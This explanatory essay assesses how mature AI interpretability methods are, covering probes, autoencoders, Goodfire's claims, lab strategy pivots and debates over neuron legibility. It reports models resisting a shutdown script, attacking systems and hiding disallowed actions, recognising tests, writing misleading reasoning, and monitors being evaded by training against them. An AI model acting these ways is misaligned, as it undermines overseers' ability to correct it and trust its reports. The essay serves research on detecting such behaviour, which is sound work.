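So far, internal methods have most clearly affected training and how researchers interpret tests, rather than decisions to release a model. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small number of partners because it could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic also chose not to publish full results from one group of misbehaviour tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, mainly because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a test. The company inferred from these statements that the model was probably also aware of the tests when it did not say so.

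## How do public claims of maturity compare with the evidence?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on the field producing something like a medical scanner for advanced AI within five to ten years. He did not claim that the methods available at the time could do either.

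Testing the 2027 goal requires deciding what counts as a problem and knowing how many there are. Suppose a team plants 50 problems in a set of models, and investigators who don't know what they are find 30. That is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%, so the result would not establish that the investigators can find most problems. The team would also have to count false leads and give the same models to investigators without white-box tools, who might find 28. Planted problems may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

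The published evidence falls far short of such a test. Agents with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) beat agents with other tools in a comparison that covered one model with one hidden objective. Anthropic's audits of real models have traced particular faults to their sources, such as the training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in the wrong language, but nobody knows how many faults those audits missed. Researchers still disagree about whether they can label the test cases for deception. Anthropic may yet meet its goal, but it would need a much larger test to show it.

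### Four meanings of progress

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review put mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's computation through its parts, on its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. The magazine had good reasons to consider the research important, including the first attribution graphs of a commercial model. But a developer can't tell from the list whether any method is accurate enough to use, because "progress" in this field can mean four different things.

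Public claims of maturity may mean that researchers can study larger models. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by an outside observer of the field, traces the excitement of 2023 to results on an artificially simple network of 512 neurons. By October 2026, Goodfire was examining Kimi K3, an open model with trillions of parameters. Goodfire's software can evidently handle a network of that size, but the explanations it produces may be no more accurate than earlier ones.

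Progress can also mean better scores on internal metrics. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model ready to say. The original lens averages over many tokens with equal weight, though some add mostly noise. The new J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate lens to each group, and combines them with learned weights that largely discard the groups with poor readings. In Anthropic's own tests, J++ revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did. An auditor using J++ might also find more problems in a model, but that would need a separate test.

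Results on practical tasks are closer to what a developer needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured whether agents could complete an investigation, and compared the NLA with other tools on the same task. A method that does well on such a task can still be too slow or unreliable to run in a product.

Finally, a claim of maturity can mean that a method is deployed. Google has put misuse probes into Gemini, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Deployment is good evidence that a company finds a method worth its running cost, but weaker evidence that the method is accurate. A company may accept many false alarms from a filter that uses little compute if a better detector checks them.

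These kinds of progress have not happened together. Google and OpenAI have deployed probes, which Astral Codex Ten calls "the dumbest possible technique", while the magazine's award was for explaining mechanisms. The claim that interpretability is already in production is true of probes, but their deployment does not make SAEs or circuits more mature.

Anthropic says on its website that it has developed techniques for understanding models' inner workings in plain language, and that these make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. Its audits support the claim about detection, because NLAs gave investigators leads that they could confirm in other ways. The claim about understanding is harder to defend, because the descriptions contain false details and nobody can check many of their claims about the model's computation.

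### What Goodfire's customers can establish

Goodfire makes stronger commercial claims than most. Its Ember platform, launched in December 2024, let customers change a model's behaviour by adjusting its features, and in 2026 the company said its probes could detect reward hacking efficiently enough to run in real time at scale. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Both figures reflect what investors and a possible buyer expect from the company, and those expectations may be based on future products.

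The claim about reward hacking covers both speed and accuracy. The speed is plausible, because a linear probe adds very little computation to the model's own. To judge the accuracy, a customer would need to know how many cheating attempts the probes miss and how many honest solutions they flag, on training runs that Goodfire did not use to build them. To judge a product that changes behaviour, the customer would need to compare it with a prompt and with ordinary fine-tuning, and measure its side effects. SAE steering scored far below both on AxBench, so a vendor that uses it needs to provide evidence that its product works.

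OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire in November 2026 could produce evidence of how well interpretability methods work in practice. Goodfire will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's staff, but will publish some as the work progresses. OpenAI announced the agreement as part of a programme of outside assessment, though Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. Signing it shows that OpenAI expects the work to be useful. OpenAI could provide stronger evidence by publishing how many problems Goodfire found that OpenAI's other monitors missed, and how many false leads Goodfire produced.

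OpenAI would also have to repeat the measurement after acting on the results. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a developer finds a direction for "cat" and penalises the model during training for using it. The concept still helps the model predict text, so training may move it to another direction. A probe for the original direction would then detect the concept less often, although the model still used it. A monitor for cheating could fail in the same way if developers trained the model to lower the monitor's score.

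### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced on 1 December 2025 that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had spent the past year turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. They say the field has produced some useful applications, but from a highly incomplete understanding of models. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far off to them, though they don't rule it out or ask other researchers to stop pursuing it.

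*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team now chooses a long-term goal and then a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. For example, if the goal is to keep future models from noticing that they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this awareness in a current model. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make the researchers more confident of reaching the goal. The team still allows exploration, but it tries to check after two weeks whether an objective task can confirm the findings.

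Nanda, who leads the team, says its work on SAEs was one reason for the change. In the first half of 2024, the team made SAEs better at reconstructing activations, but he says he learned little about whether the technique was useful. The team learned more once it tested SAEs on tasks, and found them useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

The team's main example of success is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. Smith and colleagues write that this revealed a misbehaviour rate of roughly 8%. Nanda adds that ambitious reverse-engineering was useless there, and that subtracting the difference between the activations for a pair of prompts worked. Both statements go further than Anthropic's results. The 8% was the highest result from 14 steering directions. Ten of those were sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and subtracting them also made the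 model mention testing less often. The experiment supports trying a simple vector first, but it doesn't show that the SAE was useless.

Nanda gives a better example of the value of simple methods in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025. Nanda's team studied a model that interfered with a shutdown script while working through a set of mathematics problems. A colleague read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the user wanted the problems finished first. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting. The investigation was useful but needed no access to the model's internals, so an interpretability team's successes are not always evidence that white-box methods work.

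### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now puts more effort into research that is likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

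Lindsey argues that the need for interpretability work has grown. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" and what drove its decisions.

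These are good reasons to work on white-box monitors, but they don't show that the monitors are accurate. Lindsey says it has become more urgent to improve and evaluate the monitors, as well as to deploy them. More than a year and a half after Amodei's essay, the team behind much of Anthropic's progress toward his goal still considers its monitoring methods unfinished.

The two changes of strategy do not prove that full decomposition is impossible. A laboratory that expects very capable models soon may drop a slow project that would eventually have succeeded. DeepMind's account is stronger evidence against the older programme than Lindsey's, because it includes disappointing test results, while much of Lindsey's case concerns what safety teams need now.

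### The dispute over understanding and metrics

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already rejected the older programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models may be too complex to explain briefly enough for a person to understand, and that years of work had produced little practical value. They would rather start with high-level patterns in a model's activations than build up from its smallest parts. Their criticism therefore applies much more to SAEs and circuits than to probes and steering vectors, which are close to what they recommend.

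Their argument about length has some force. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, about three million times as much as a book of 100,000 words. But a useful explanation can leave out almost all of the detail. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to the field, compares language models to steam engines, which people built before anyone had a theory of how they worked. The theory that followed, thermodynamics, relates a gas's pressure to its temperature without tracking each molecule. Thermodynamics can skip that detail because it predicts averages over enormous numbers of molecules, whereas a safety investigator may be looking for one rare exception.

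Other critics have the opposite complaint, that the pragmatic turn rewards metrics at the expense of understanding. Working with a model's internals takes extra work, and a pragmatic programme compares the results with those of black-box methods that don't require it. This comparison may lead researchers to drop lines of research that would have produced useful results later. Some critics also argue that major discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have named the applications of their theories in advance, so a check after two weeks would have counted against them.

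A single metric also may not show what has changed. Suppose a steering vector reduces deceptive answers on a test from 20% to 10%. The model may have become more honest, become better at recognising the test, or started refusing more questions. All three would give the same score, but a developer could rely on only the first. Knowing the mechanism would help developers predict what happens outside the test. NLAs have a related weakness, because researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to a particular sentence in a description.

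Researchers who pursue understanding for its own sake also need tests that they can fail. SAE features from random networks received label scores similar to those from trained ones, so these scores, the usual measure of understanding, did not show whether a network had learned anything. Sharkey and colleagues, who support reverse-engineering, acknowledge that current methods of decomposing networks "lack solid theoretical foundations". A laboratory can reasonably fund long-term research on those foundations, but a developer choosing a monitor this year should give more weight to results on practical tasks.

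### The claim that networks are already legible

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire revived hopes for the ambitious programme with an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons have one main function, which researchers had failed to recognise. Cammarata had helped to establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote influential research on circuits in image models in 2020 and started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically, which could explain very few of them. Those results strengthened the belief in superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

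Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped contours. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Other neurons seem to have acquired related meanings one after another. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation.

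In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, separately counts each neuron's two activation directions, or poles. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

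A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The main doubt is what counts as a single meaning. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and Cammarata's 90% includes neurons with small, related offshoots. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

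Hyperdimensional's essay unintentionally illustrates the risk. It describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, which seem unrelated until somebody notices that Italy produces them all. An ingenious person or a language model can find a connection between the items on almost any list, so an explanation also has to predict new cases. If the Italian explanation is right, the neuron should respond to Italian bicycle parts but not to a red sports car from Germany.

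Cammarata's V-shape explanation makes predictions of this kind, and the snail's shell is a useful negative case. A stricter control would mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and ask the same judge whether the mixture has one main job. If the judge said yes for 60% of these mixtures, a score of 90% for real neurons would be much less impressive.

Even correct labels for every neuron might not explain what the model does, because neurons act together. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Cammarata argues, however, that explanations constrain one another, like the words in a crossword, so the work gets easier as more neurons are explained. He thinks understanding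 a whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept, such as deception. He says the idea that this may be most of what the field needs is highly speculative.

Dean W. Ball of OpenAI suggested that the day Cammarata's essay was published might be among the most important in the history of deep learning. Interpretability researchers were calmer, and Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Mowshowitz considers it an important advance in understanding how language models form, but sees no sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

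Hyperdimensional expresses hope that, if he is right, developers could deactivate the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving, and watch deployed models with something like a near-perfect brain scan. Readable neurons would help with both, but a developer would still have to find which combinations of neurons produce deception and what else those neurons do. The 90% figure does not measure a monitor's error rate or an edit's success rate.

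### Why Nanda does not expect high confidence

Nanda once hoped that interpretability would let researchers understand models deeply and reliably. By July 2025 he thought this most ambitious vision was probably dead, according to Wiblin. He had come to think the field had a high chance of being moderately important, instead of a low chance of being enormously important.

He warns that popular early results often turned out to mean less than people thought, and gives the fact-editing method ROME as an example. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model may give directions to Rome, as if its knowledge had changed. But the edit may have added a very strong new record without deleting the old one. If a user then writes that they love the Eiffel Tower and asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer "Rome". The original researchers found something real about how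 models use facts, but they did not show that the old fact was gone.

He does not expect internal methods to provide high confidence, because it is difficult to prove that deception is absent. Investigators who could explain 99% of a model's computation would still not know whether deception was in the remaining 1%. They also have no independent record of what the model is thinking to check their tools against, and a capable model might learn to organise its computation in ways the tools miss.

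Black-box methods have these problems too. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and its written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. In one experiment that Nanda describes, researchers asked models which of two elements had the larger atomic number, then swapped the order of the names. The models sometimes gave inconsistent answers and wrote reasoning to support each, without mentioning that the order had influenced them.

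Nanda therefore favours combining several imperfect safeguards that fail in different cases. Suppose a probe, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and a set of behavioural tests each miss 10% of dangerous cases. Together they miss only 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same cases. Developers cannot yet measure this overlap for deception because they cannot confidently label the examples they would need.
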